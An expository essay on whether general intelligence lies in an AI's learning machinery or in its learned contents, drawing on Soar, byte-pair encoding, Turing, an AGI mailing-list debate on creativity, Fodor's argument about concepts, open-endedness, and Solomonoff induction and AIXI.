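# Does general intelligence lie in the learning machinery or in what has been learned?

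## Learning machinery and learned contents

A learning system is a machine or animal whose behaviour depends on its past experience. It has two layers, its learning machinery and its learned contents. The machinery is the set of mechanisms that form, store and combine concepts. A concept is a reusable internal unit that lets the system recognise, predict or act on a class of things. The contents are everything the system has acquired through its machinery, including facts, concepts, skills and rules of thumb. A child who grows up speaking French and one who grows up speaking Japanese have the same kind of machinery but different contents.

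Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI) want to build machines that can handle as wide a range of tasks as people can, but they disagree about how much the learning machinery and the learned contents each matter. Many hold that their task is to build the machinery, which can stay fixed while the contents grow without limit. Some critics reply that a fixed algorithm, one whose rules do not change while it runs, can never yield open-ended behaviour, which keeps producing things that an observer finds both new and learnable. Other critics think that most of a system's capability comes from the contents.

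Cognitive scientists have drawn the same distinction for decades. *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition* (Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom, 1996) expresses it as the equation behaviour = architecture × content. Soar is a program that Laird, Rosenbloom and their teacher Allen Newell began around 1980 as a single theory of human thought. Its architecture is a fixed set of mechanisms that do nothing without content to work on.

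The 1996 account describes a simulated baseball pitcher, Joe Rookie, who must choose between a curve ball and a fast ball and knows nothing that favours either. Soar is built to respond to any such tie by setting up a subgoal to break it. While working on the subgoal, the model retrieves a memory of a windy game in which a fast ball to a left-handed batter led to a home run, so it chooses the curve ball. Soar then stores a new association that favours the curve ball when the day is windy, the batter is left-handed and the same two pitches are on offer. No tie arises the next time those conditions occur together. Joe has gained this knowledge without any change to the program. Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) still describes Soar as a fixed infrastructure that learns, encodes and applies knowledge.

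Whether something counts as architecture or content depends on which level of the system is being considered. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a word processor, which is architecture for the documents people write with it and content for the computer that runs it.

### Four levels, and when each one changes

Neural networks, which now dominate the field, are large webs of simple arithmetic units whose connections carry adjustable numbers called weights. Their learning machinery and learned contents are better separated into four levels than two.

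| Level | In a language model | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | The procedure that adjusts the weights | When engineers write a new one |
| Architecture | The layout of the network: its layers and their connections | When engineers design a new model |
| Stored contents | The weights | At every step of training; seldom after release |
| Working state | The numbers computed from the text at hand | With every new piece of text; gone when the session ends |

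The usual learning rule is gradient descent. The network makes a prediction, and the training program measures the error. For each weight *w*, the program then computes the gradient *g*, which is how fast the error would grow if *w* increased, and replaces *w* with *w* − *ηg*, where *η* is a small number that sets the step size. This formula stays the same throughout training, but the steps differ because *g* depends on the data and the current weights.

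A model's weights mostly stay fixed after release. Providers update deployed models centrally, every few weeks or months rather than after each conversation, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). What a user teaches the model between updates is held in its working state, and *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) notes that it is lost when the session ends. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories but cannot form lasting new ones. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the weights hold a "hazy recollection" of the training text, while the material in the prompt is more like working memory. A model asked about a book will give a roughly correct answer, and a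 much better one if the relevant chapter is in the prompt.

A system can learn even when its model's weights are frozen. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a model with fixed weights and an external memory, where it stored plain-English rules drawn from each task it had attempted. The learned contents accumulated in this memory, which the table above does not include. On a benchmark of banking tasks, pass-or-fail verdicts alone raised the success rate to 1.6 times that of the same model with only the policy documents to consult, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times.

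Behrouz and colleagues go further and deny that the learning rule and the architecture are different in kind. Many learning rules keep a memory of their own, such as a running average of recent gradients, so they too store and compress their past inputs. In the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, the attention blocks adapt to every piece of incoming text, so the paper assigns them an update frequency of infinity. The feed-forward blocks, which hold much of the long-term knowledge, never adapt after training, so their frequency is zero. On this view, the four levels are points on a scale of speed. That seems right as far as it goes, and in-context learning (a model's improvement at a task from material in its prompt, with no change to its weights) makes the levels even harder to separate. But for any particular system, one can still ask which parts change, how often,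 and by what procedure.

### A program with one rule

The levels are easier to see in a very small learner such as byte-pair encoding. Its only rule is to find the most frequent adjacent pair of symbols and merge it into a new symbol. Philip Gage introduced the method in 1994. Developers of language models now use it to cut text into the units their models process, as Kozma and Voderholzer (2024) describe in *Theoretical Analysis of Byte-Pair Encoding*.

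Give the program the text "abababcabab", which has eleven symbols drawn from a vocabulary of three. The pair "ab" occurs five times, "ba" three times, and "bc" and "ca" once each. The program therefore creates a new symbol X for "ab" and rewrites the text as XXXcXX. Now the most frequent pair is XX. In the run of three it overlaps with itself, so the program works from left to right, merges the first two and leaves the third. With Y standing for XX, the text becomes YXcY:

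abababcabab → XXXcXX → YXcY

The string has shrunk from eleven symbols to four, and the vocabulary has grown from three to five. No pair now occurs twice, so no pair is worth merging. The learning rule is the instruction to merge. The architecture is a string of symbols plus a table in which each entry joins two symbols. The stored contents are the entries X = ab and Y = XX, and the working state is the string at each moment.

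The program could not have formed Y at the start, because Y is made of Xs and there were none. Once it had learned X, the same rule could form Y in the next step. What the program has learned also applies to new text. Using this table, it shortens "cababc" to cYc at once.

How good the learned contents are depends on the learning rule, and a cleverer rule would do better with the same data. Kozma and Voderholzer give the example of the string "aabaaaba", which is "aaba" written twice. Three merges can capture this repetition and reduce the string to ZZ. But the program merges the most frequent pair, and when several pairs tie it takes the one that comes first. It therefore starts with "aa" and is left with Zaba after three merges. They prove that this rule always achieves at least a third of the greatest possible saving, but that on some inputs it achieves no more than about 43 per cent.

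A second limit, which choosing pairs more cleverly would not remove, is that the program cannot learn a general pattern such as "any symbol repeated", which covers aa, bb, cc and so on. A human reader easily sees this pattern in the text "aabbccdd", but every pair occurs only once, so the program has nothing to merge. On a longer text it may give "aa" one symbol and "bb" another, but this will not help it with "ee". Each original letter stands for exactly one string, and merging two symbols joins their strings into one longer string, so every symbol the program creates also stands for exactly one string. A symbol for "any symbol repeated" would have to stand for many. More text can therefore keep adding to the vocabulary, but it will never add a symbol for a pattern that covers many different strings.

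This limit comes from the particular rule, not from the rule being fixed. Another fixed procedure, anti-unification, forms the concepts that pair-merging cannot. It compares two expressions, keeps the parts that match and puts a variable wherever they differ. In an example from *Anti-unification and Generalization* (Cerna and Kutsia, 2023), the inputs are f(a, g(a, b)) and f(c, g(c, d)). The first has *a* in both places where the second has *c*, so both places get the same variable, *x*. The variable *y* replaces *b* and *d*. The result, f(x, g(x, y)), records that the same thing occurs twice, whatever it is. Given "aa" and "bb" as pairs, the procedure returns *xx*. A mailing-list dispute about AGI was about whether every fixed program is confined to a "box" of this sort, and the two procedures suggest that the answer depends on what the fixed rules are.

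Psychologists have asked whether human learning machinery comes with variables built in. The textbook evidence that infants learn abstract rules now looks much less secure. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of syllable triplets with a pattern such as "ga ti ti", then tested them on new syllables. Nearly all the infants listened longer when the new triplets broke the pattern. In *ManyBabies 3*, Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in 30 laboratories with infants aged five to twelve months. Among the 650 infants with usable data, listening times for matching and broken patterns did not differ, and a Bayesian analysis favoured "no effect" by about 30 to 1. Listening time is an indirect measure, so the infants may have an ability that the test fails to show.

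### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed what people now call the Turing test, Alan Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He wanted a quicker method because writing a program for the test by hand seemed slow. He estimated that he could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if none of their work had to be discarded.

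Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook: "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." If so, the child program would be easy to write. He assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. He thought it would need instruction in some language as well as rewards and punishments, because a teacher who can only reward and punish conveys no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. He had tried to teach one simple child machine, but admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

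Turing was less sure how much to build in. The child machine could be as simple as possible, or it could start with a complete system of logical inference. Even with that system, he thought, it would need further rules for choosing among the many steps that logic permits at any point, such as a rule against using a method once another has proved quicker. Some of these rules would come from the teacher and others from the machine's own experience. In his view, the choice of steps separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one, though both may reason soundly. A good part of intelligence would therefore lie in what the machine learned, even with the logic built in.

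Turing then asked how a machine could change its rules by learning. The rules should describe completely how the machine will react, whatever its history and whatever changes it undergoes, so they are "time-invariant". He accepted this, but answered that the rules that change in learning are of a less pretentious kind, "claiming only an ephemeral validity", and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. He did not spell out the parallel, but the natural reading is that Congress passes and repeals laws while the procedure for making them stays the same.

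The pair-merging program fits Turing's answer. It learned the rule "Replace ab by X" by following a fixed rule, "Merge the most frequent pair". Turing's answer shows that learning and fixed rules are compatible, but it leaves open how far the learning can go. The pair-merging example shows that it may not go far.

### Three questions

People who argue about machinery and contents are often addressing different questions. One may be asking whether learning machinery is necessary for general intelligence, another whether it is sufficient without rich contents, and a third which of the two is harder to build. The answers are largely independent. Turing, for example, thought learning machinery was necessary in practice, far from sufficient, and probably small.

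Whether learning is necessary depends largely on whether one means building an intelligent system or running it. In principle, sixty programmers could build one in fifty years without a learner. But Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that a finished system must go on learning. A person working on a hard problem or holding a conversation constantly updates a store of ideas, and later thinking depends on those updates. Without them, he wrote, the trained part of a mind would be "like an amnesiac". Byrnes was writing at the time of GPT-3, and the contrast he drew with language models is less sharp now that a model can notice and correct a mistake within a single prompt. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, reached a similar view by a different argument. He told Patel in November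 2025 that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning, which goes on throughout a system's use. He imagined a superintelligence as an eager fifteen-year-old who knows little but can learn any job.

A fifteen-year-old, though, has had fifteen years to acquire language, common sense and the habit of being taught, which matters to whether learning machinery alone is sufficient for general intelligence. Karpathy told Patel that language models may be hampered by how much they have memorized, because they rely on it and do badly on problems unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving strategies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, doubted that the two can be separated so neatly. He thought a version of himself with equal raw intelligence and far less knowledge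 would "effectively be kind of dumb". By Karpathy's account, the model learns those strategies in training, from patterns in text, so they too are learned contents, though very general ones, and the two men disagree about which contents a mind can do without.

Byrnes held that people can design learning algorithms because these rest on simple general principles, such as that "things are often composed of other things". Pair-merging uses that principle and almost nothing else. What the algorithms learn is extremely complicated, because the world is, and no one could write it by hand. But a simple algorithm can still be hard to find. Nobody had invented the transformer in 2015, and once it existed, training it took mostly text and computing power.

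In one small test, Karpathy rebuilt Yann LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and applied 33 years of improvements in algorithms, which halved its error. To reduce the error further, he had to enlarge the training set tenfold and train for much longer. Digit recognition is a narrow task, and extra data helps only a learner that can use it. But Karpathy told Patel that the field as a whole followed the same pattern, in which algorithms, data and computing all had to improve together and none was far ahead of the others.

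## Can a program with fixed rules produce anything new?

Between 2008 and 2013, members of a mailing list for AGI researchers argued on and off about whether a program can be creative. Most of them wanted to build learning machinery. Mike Tintner, a persistent critic, told them that no algorithm had ever produced anything new and none ever would.

The case for building a learner was already familiar. Peter Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, held that the mark of general intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills, however few a system starts with. Many AI projects of the time were typing in huge databases of facts and writing code for each skill separately. Voss, who was building a prototype AGI, thought much of this work would be wasted, because a good learner would gather the same knowledge mostly by itself and keep it up to date. He admitted that generality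 makes a system less efficient, and that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would not have become champion if its designers had also wanted it to learn language and direct air traffic.

Voss called autonomous concept formation one of the key tests of intelligence. An undated essay from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes research on future technologies, similarly describes forming new concepts as the ability programs lacked. Programmers could already handle almost any well-specified task by writing a static ontology, a list of concepts together with the code to recognise, predict and act on whatever falls under them. But people learn between one and ten new words a day all their lives, and their concepts keep splitting, merging and changing. The most general method known for inventing concepts was search, in which a program generates candidates and tests them. A well-prepared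 search might invent one fairly sophisticated concept, but it then tended to stall, and someone had to prepare another search for the next.

### Tintner's objection

In January 2008 Tintner defined a program as a prior set of instructions that determines an agent's actions, like a precise itinerary for a journey. He thought people work by "free composition" instead. In his example, a hungry person finds nothing suitable in the fridge and only then wonders where else there might be food. The search may lead to a restaurant or under the sofa, and no instructions for that journey existed when it began. Tintner made no exception for genetic algorithms, which produce solutions by mixing and mutating earlier ones. He wrote that their results surprise the programmer only because the programmer could not think through the consequences of the instructions.

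By October 2012 Tintner was demanding one example of "a single new element" that an algorithm had produced. Ben Goertzel, who led an AGI project called OpenCog, had written software in 1994 that improvised music. Tintner dismissed such work as trivially new combinations of old elements. In a later message he compared an algorithm to the punched roll of a player piano. The piano can sound any key at any moment, but the roll presses particular keys in a particular order. In his view, a more complicated algorithm is a bigger collection of rolls and still plays only the tunes on them.

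The piano image does not quite fit a learning program, whose behaviour depends on its experience as well as its code. But Tintner also raised a question that is harder to answer. He described a learner as something that tries a set of options, keeps the best and updates its estimates, and he asked people who build learners who defines that set. In chess, the rules do. Tintner imagined a robot that must find a box of diamonds in a warehouse after an earthquake has thrown everything about. The robot cannot consult a list of possible routes and grips, because it will not know what they are until it is some way into the heap. If the programmer supplies the options, the programmer has done the creative part. Otherwise the program needs a way to find them, and Tintner did not believe that an algorithm could provide one.

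He did think that a machine could, if it were programmed "nondeterministically", so that it may press any key that suits its goal. But an ordinary program could do the same, because a deterministic machine can imitate a nondeterministic one by following each possible choice in turn, a standard result in the theory of computation. Random choices are not essential either. A reader commenting on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Lawful Creativity* pointed out that a genetic algorithm needs only some way to generate candidates similar to its best ones so far, and that trying all the similar candidates in order would work about as well as random mutation.

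It is easy to write a program that plays new tunes. It could play every one-note tune on an 88-key piano, then every two-note tune, then every three-note tune, and so on. Leaving rhythm aside, it would eventually reach every tune of finite length, including those nobody has composed yet. But the program would be useless, because it has no way to pick out the tunes worth hearing and there are far too many to play. There are about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ tunes of ten notes, which would take nearly 900,000 years to play at a million tunes a second.

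### Replies on the list

Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, replied in January 2008 with five ways of teaching a child calculus:

1. The teacher dictates every step, and the child carries them out blindly.
2. The teacher gives general rules, and the child works out which ones fit the problem.
3. The teacher adds the background to the rules, but the child may only memorise it.
4. The teacher explains the whole of mathematics, so that the child sees how its parts bear on calculus.
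5. The teacher shows the child how to learn anything at all and hands over a mathematics book. The child masters the subject well enough to do original research.

Nobody would say that the fifth child was just following the teacher's program. Loosemore thought critics pictured every program as the first case, whereas AGI researchers were working on the fifth. Their programs would determine how the computer learned, and almost everything after that would depend on what it encountered.

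This shows that a program need not be an itinerary, but not that anyone can write the fifth kind of program. A human child already has learning machinery that the teacher did not have to design, and Tintner doubted that programmers could supply an equivalent.

Aaron Hosford, a programmer who also wrote songs, described in October 2012 how he composed. He fiddled on the guitar until he heard something interesting, worked out what he had played, and built on it, keeping whatever sounded good. The only part he thought would be very hard to program was the measure of what sounds good, which he believed evolution had built into people. When Tintner pressed him, he answered that "every system has a box", including the human brain, though some boxes are larger than others. He argued that people feel they think outside the box because some of their thoughts are new to them, but the capabilities behind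 those thoughts were there from the beginning.

Hosford thus accepted that a program has built-in limits, but held that a person has them too. He gave no measure of how large the human box is, and in that message he did not distinguish the box from what fills it. He came closer to that distinction later that month, in an exchange with another member, Jim Bromer. Some classes of words, such as prepositions, hardly grow, while speakers easily add to others, such as nouns and verbs. Hosford suggested that prepositions correspond to relationships built into the human mind.

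He was building a semantic network, a web of concepts joined by labelled links, and Tintner had challenged him to explain how it would handle the endless ways of relating a cat to a bear. Hosford told Bromer that three basic kinds of link would be enough for an expanding set of relations, because each relation could be a node. To record that the cat cuddled the bear, a program would create a node for this particular link and join it to "cat" as the source, "bear" as the sink and "cuddled" as the type. A new verb needs a new node but no new kind of basic link, so the format can stay fixed while the relations multiply. However, the format alone does not determine which relations are plausible or worth considering.

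In December 2013 Hosford described the autoencoder, a neural network that finds some categories without being given them. It learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. In his example, the network must encode five numbers in three middle units and then reproduce all five. It can succeed only by finding regularities that let three numbers represent five. This partly answers Tintner's question, because a fixed rule derives the categories from the data. Bromer was sceptical, writing that if finding the significant features of an environment were that easy, AGI would be easy too.

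Tintner predicted in 2012 that algorithms would never pass any Turing test, because real conversation is full of new combinations of concepts. That prediction has since failed. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at once and then say which was which. GPT-4.5, instructed to play a human character, was judged to be the human in 73 per cent of its tests. But language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so a defender of Tintner could still say that the program only combined old elements in new ways.

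### What counts as new

Whether that defence works depends on what "new" means, and the people on the list were not using the word in the same way. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2010), in *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?*, distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in human history. A schoolchild who rediscovers a textbook theorem has been creative in the first sense only. Boden also describes three ways in which creative ideas come about:

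| Kind | What happens | Boden's examples of programs |
|---|---|---|
| Combination | Familiar ideas come together in an unfamiliar way | JAPE, which makes punning riddles |
| Exploration | Someone finds a new possibility within an existing style of thought | AARON, which draws, and Emmy, which composes in the style of Bach and others |
| Transformation | Someone changes the style itself, so that previously unthinkable ideas become possible | Evolutionary art programs that alter their own rules |

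Tintner required transformation when he judged programs. He did not count a new tune, and he thought a musical robot worth the name would have to try to invent new sounds and instruments. But his main example of human creativity in language, the many things a cat might do to a bear, involved only combination. "The cat punched the bear" rearranges old elements, so it would fail the standard he applied to music software. His opponents tended to offer examples of exploration, such as a melody or a chess move that people would call creative if a person had made it. Much of the disagreement came from these shifting standards.

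Boden considered transformation relatively easy to program, even though it looks like the kind of creativity that fixed rules should rule out. An evolutionary art program randomly changes its current rules, and the best results breed the next generation. When Boden wrote, a person usually had to choose the best images, because nobody could state aesthetic values clearly enough for a computer to apply. Chemists designing drug molecules could often state their criteria, so their programs also selected the best molecules. This fits Hosford's account of songwriting, in which variations were easy to generate but hard to judge.

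The computer scientist Alan Bundy, commenting on Boden's essay, doubted that exploration and transformation are really different. Rugby players explore what the rules allow. The governing board transforms the game by changing the rules, but it does so by exploring a larger space of possible rules with its own criteria, such as safety and appeal to spectators. In the same way, a program that rewrites its rules is exploring a space of rules. Bundy added that a human programmer has usually built the larger space and so has done the hard part. This is Tintner's complaint applied to the larger space, and Hosford's reply also applies there, since people did not design the mental equipment with which they change the rules of rugby.

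### Lovelace and the all-knowing observer

The complaint that a program cannot produce anything new is much older than electronic computers. In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". In her view, it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, but the instructions had to come from them. She did not think this limited it to arithmetic, and suggested that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between notes in a suitable form.

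Turing answered in 1950 that machines frequently surprised him. He thought the objection rested on a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians, who assume that a mind immediately sees everything that follows from a fact it learns. Someone can know the rules of chess, for instance, without knowing the best opening move. Tintner responded that such surprise reflects the programmer's limits, not creativity in the machine.

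Goertzel took up this point in *Can Computers Be Creative?* (2012), a dialogue he wrote partly in response to the quarrel with Tintner. The sceptic in it says that computers only rearrange what people put into them, whereas people are capable of "radical novelty". The other speaker replies that novelty is relative to an observer. Someone watching a pot of water heat up needs a new word, such as "bubble", to describe it when it boils. An observer who tracked every particle and knew the laws of physics would have predicted the boiling and would need no new word. Likewise, a program may surprise its users even though an observer who knew everything about its code, state and inputs could predict all that it does.

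The sceptic must then explain why no such observer is possible for a brain. The physicist Roger Penrose has appealed to undiscovered physics, but Goertzel saw no evidence for it in neuroscience or current physical theory. The feeling that an idea is radically new is weak evidence that it is, because the conscious part of a mind has only a coarse view of the rest and would be surprised by the mind's ideas anyway. If computers cannot produce anything new because they are predictable in principle, then on present physics the same is probably true of people, so Lovelace's objection has little force against machines in particular.

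### Fodor's argument about concepts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made Tintner's question about options more exact in *The Language of Thought* (1975). Suppose an experimenter shows people cards, says which ones are "flurg", and waits for them to work out that a card is flurg if it is green or triangular. To test that hypothesis, they must already be able to think "green or triangular", so the experiment teaches them what "flurg" means but gives them no concept they couldn't have framed before. If people learn all concepts by forming and testing hypotheses, then no one can learn a concept that the mind they started with could not express. Fodor accepted that a great many concepts would have to be innate, which most of his readers found incredible.

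Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, replied in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) with an account of how children learn to count. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three" and further, but hand over a random handful when asked for three toys. They learn what "one" means, then some months later "two", then "three". After that they grasp the rest of the list more or less together, because they notice that moving to the next word goes with adding one object. On Carey's account, the words in the memorised list are at first placeholders with almost no meaning. The child then gives them meanings and can think about exactly seven things, which nothing in the earlier system could represent. Carey calls this process bootstrapping.

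Critics have found Fodor's problem in the crucial step, because a child who notices that the next number word means one more must already be able to consider that hypothesis. Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield added in 2006 that the child's evidence also fits a number system that cycles back to the start, as the hours do on a clock. Something in the child must therefore already favour the ordinary numbers.

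Another response is to accept Fodor's logic but question its importance. In *The Child as Hacker* (2020), Joshua Rule, Joshua Tenenbaum and Steven Piantadosi compare a child's knowledge to computer code. The child keeps improving it, as a programmer would, by adding functions, reorganising them and building new specialised languages from old ones. A general-purpose programming language can express every computable procedure with a handful of basic instructions. A mind that began with such a language would neither gain nor need more expressive power in Fodor's sense, but learning would change which ideas it could reach in practice.

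A learner can greatly shorten a search by reusing what it has already learned. Suppose it has ten basic symbols and must find a concept that takes twelve of them to write down. There are 10¹², or a trillion, strings of that length. Now suppose the concept consists of three four-symbol parts, and the learner meets each part first in a simpler problem. Finding each part means searching at most 10,000 strings. Once the learner has given each part its own symbol, it has thirteen symbols and needs only three of them to write the concept, which leaves 2,197 strings to try. This reduces the search from a trillion candidates to about 32,000 without changing the learner's rules. The saving depends on each part being useful enough on its own for the learner to find it and keep it.

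Fodor's argument therefore matters most when the starting language is weak. The pair-merging program, for example, can never express "any symbol repeated", however much experience it has. A learner whose starting language is general enough is limited mainly by the time and data available.

### Possibilities that no one can list

Fodor's argument concerns what a learner can represent. In 2022, the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli argued instead from the uses that things in the world can have. Kauffman's favourite example is a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. There is no complete list of its uses and no rule for generating one, because the uses depend on what else is around and on what someone is trying to do. Organisms find and exploit such uses all the time. The three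 argued that an algorithm cannot do this, because it works within a space of possibilities laid down in advance.

They linked this ability to agency. Freethink's *Where AI and organisms differ and what it means for AGI*, a journalist's summary of their paper, contrasts an eagle with a camera drone. Both scan the ground and react to what they find, but the drone has no wants. Things can be good or bad for the eagle, and it may also swoop just for fun. The researchers concluded that evolution could not go beyond a predetermined space of possibilities unless organisms acted on their surroundings as agents. They also concluded that AGI is impossible with algorithms as we know them.

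The premise about the screwdriver seems right, but the conclusion does not follow. A program can find a use for an object without having a list of its uses. A robot that can estimate an object's shape, weight and stiffness could check, when a door needs holding open, whether a screwdriver would do it, even if the robot's designers had never thought of wedges. The robot relies on a fixed way of describing objects, so the question is again how much that description can express, as it was with Fodor. As for agency, a machine may well have no wants of its own, but a person can give it a goal without knowing how to reach it.

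Freethink's summary also says that nobody can program common sense, the handling of ambiguity or the creation of new knowledge because nobody can define them. But learning machinery is useful because it can learn things its builders cannot define. No one has a definition of a cat that a computer could apply to photographs, but neural networks learned to recognise cats from examples.

### A definition of open-endedness

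A single new result does not show that a system can keep producing them. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a definition of systems that can. It calls a system open-ended for a given observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable.

The system produces a sequence of artifacts, which might be drawings, theorems or ways of playing a game. An observer who has seen the artifacts up to time *t* predicts the one that will appear at a later time *T*. The loss ℓ(*t*, *T*) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E stands for its average over chance. The two conditions are:

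- Novelty: for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is always on the way.
- Learnability: whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. Seeing more of the past always makes a given future artifact easier to predict.

A television showing random noise fails the first condition because the viewer soon learns the statistics of the noise, and after that nothing gets harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary, unrelated channels, it fails the second, because past channels don't help the viewer predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer as well as the system. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that keeps designing new aircraft. A mouse could not learn from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge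 of aerospace might find nothing new in them, but for a student of engineering the machine would be open-ended.

By this definition, a program with fixed rules can be open-ended if it has a source of chance. For example, a walker might toss a coin every second and take one step left or right depending on the result. At time *t*, an observer's best guess is that the walker will be in the same place at a later time *T*, and the average squared error of that guess is *T* − *t*. The walk is novel because the error grows without limit as *T* moves further away, and learnable because the error shrinks as *t* gets closer to *T*. A few lines of code and a coin are therefore open-ended for anyone who wants to know where the walker is, though few people do. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide what is interesting, through the choice of loss. They give human observers priority because the aim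 is to produce new things that people value, which is again the hard part.

The definition also allows for systems that are open-ended only for a while. Any deterministic machine with finite memory and no outside input is limited in this way, because it has a finite number of states and must eventually repeat itself. In practice the novelty can run out much sooner. AdA, a DeepMind agent, learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants, and its growing skills kept surprising human observers for about a month of training. Then the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network.

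## AIXI and the provable limits of a fixed learner

AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that can be defined in one line. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI starts with almost no knowledge of its surroundings and must learn the rest, so it is the purest case of learning machinery without learned content. Mathematicians have proved much about what such a learner can do and what no fixed program can do.

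### Predicting with every program at once

AIXI builds on a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The task is to forecast the next bit of a sequence of 0s and 1s, which can encode any kind of data. Solomonoff's method considers every program that might be producing the sequence:

1. Choose a universal machine *U*, a computer that can run any program. Each program *p* is a string of bits, and ℓ(*p*) is its length.
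2. Give *p* the weight 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), which is the chance of writing *p* by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Every extra bit halves the weight.
3. Discard the programs whose output disagrees with the data *x* seen so far, and add up the weights of the others. Call the total *M*(*x*).
4. Forecast a 1 with probability *M*(*x*1) / *M*(*x*), where *x*1 means *x* followed by a 1. This is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs whose next bit is 1.

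Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that there are only three kinds of program. "All 0s" takes four bits to write and "Repeat 01" takes six, so their weights are 1/16 and 1/64. The third kind consists of the two-bit instruction "Copy" followed by the very bits it is to print. The copying programs together have a weight of 1/4, spread evenly over all sequences, so each new bit of data rules out half of them. If the data are 010101…, the shares of the remaining weight change as follows:

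| Bits seen | All 0s | Repeat 01 | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 5% | 76% |
| 2 | 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 0 | 94% | 6% |
| 12 | 0 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

After eight bits, the method assigns a probability of 97 per cent to the correct next bit. The full method considers infinitely many more programs, including one that repeats 01 for a thousand bits and then prints only 1s. That program also fits the data so far, but it has to specify where the change comes. This makes it about ten bits longer than "Repeat 01", so it gets only about a thousandth of the weight.

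The main theorem limits how much the method can lose while it learns. A forecaster that gives probability *P* to the bit that comes next loses −log₂ *P* bits, so an even guess loses one bit and a confident correct forecast loses almost nothing. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) shows that the total loss of a mixture of predictors never exceeds that of any one member by more than −log₂ *w* bits, where *w* is that member's starting weight. "Repeat 01" loses nothing on this sequence and has a weight of 2⁻⁶, so the mixture can lose at most six bits, however long the sequence continues. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives the true bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most six times.

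The same holds for any sequence that a program can generate. The number of mistakes is at most the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence, called its Kolmogorov complexity, or *K*. If the source involves chance, like a loaded die, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities, provided a program can compute those probabilities.

But no computer can carry out the method, because some programs run forever without printing another bit, and no general procedure can identify them all. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that a computer can approach the correct values from below but cannot tell how close it is.

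### From prediction to action

AIXI adds actions and rewards. In each cycle *k* it takes an action *a*ₖ and receives an observation *o*ₖ and a reward *r*ₖ, and this continues until the last cycle, *m*. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing an action, in which the parentheses after "max" and Σ show what each one ranges over:

*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ*r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] Σ(*q* : *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

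The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each *q* is a program for a possible environment, which takes in actions and returns observations and rewards. The last sum adds up the weights of all the environments that would respond to these actions with these observations and rewards, so any environment that contradicts the past is excluded. The square brackets contain the total reward still to come. Each of the other sums averages over what the environment might do next, and each "max" picks the best action given what AIXI will know by then. "Arg max" returns the first action of the best plan.

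Suppose that only two environments remain, with programs of five and seven bits. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/128, so AIXI assigns the first a probability of 80 per cent. The left lever gives a reward of 1 in both environments. The right lever gives nothing in the first and 3 in the second. With one cycle to go, AIXI pulls the left lever, because the right lever's expected reward is only 0.6. With three cycles to go, it tries the right lever first. If that gives 3, AIXI keeps pulling it for a total of 9. If it gives nothing, AIXI switches to the left lever for a total of 2. The expected total is 3.4, compared with 3 for pulling the left lever every time. This exploration follows from planning over the mixture of environments and does not have to be programmed separately.

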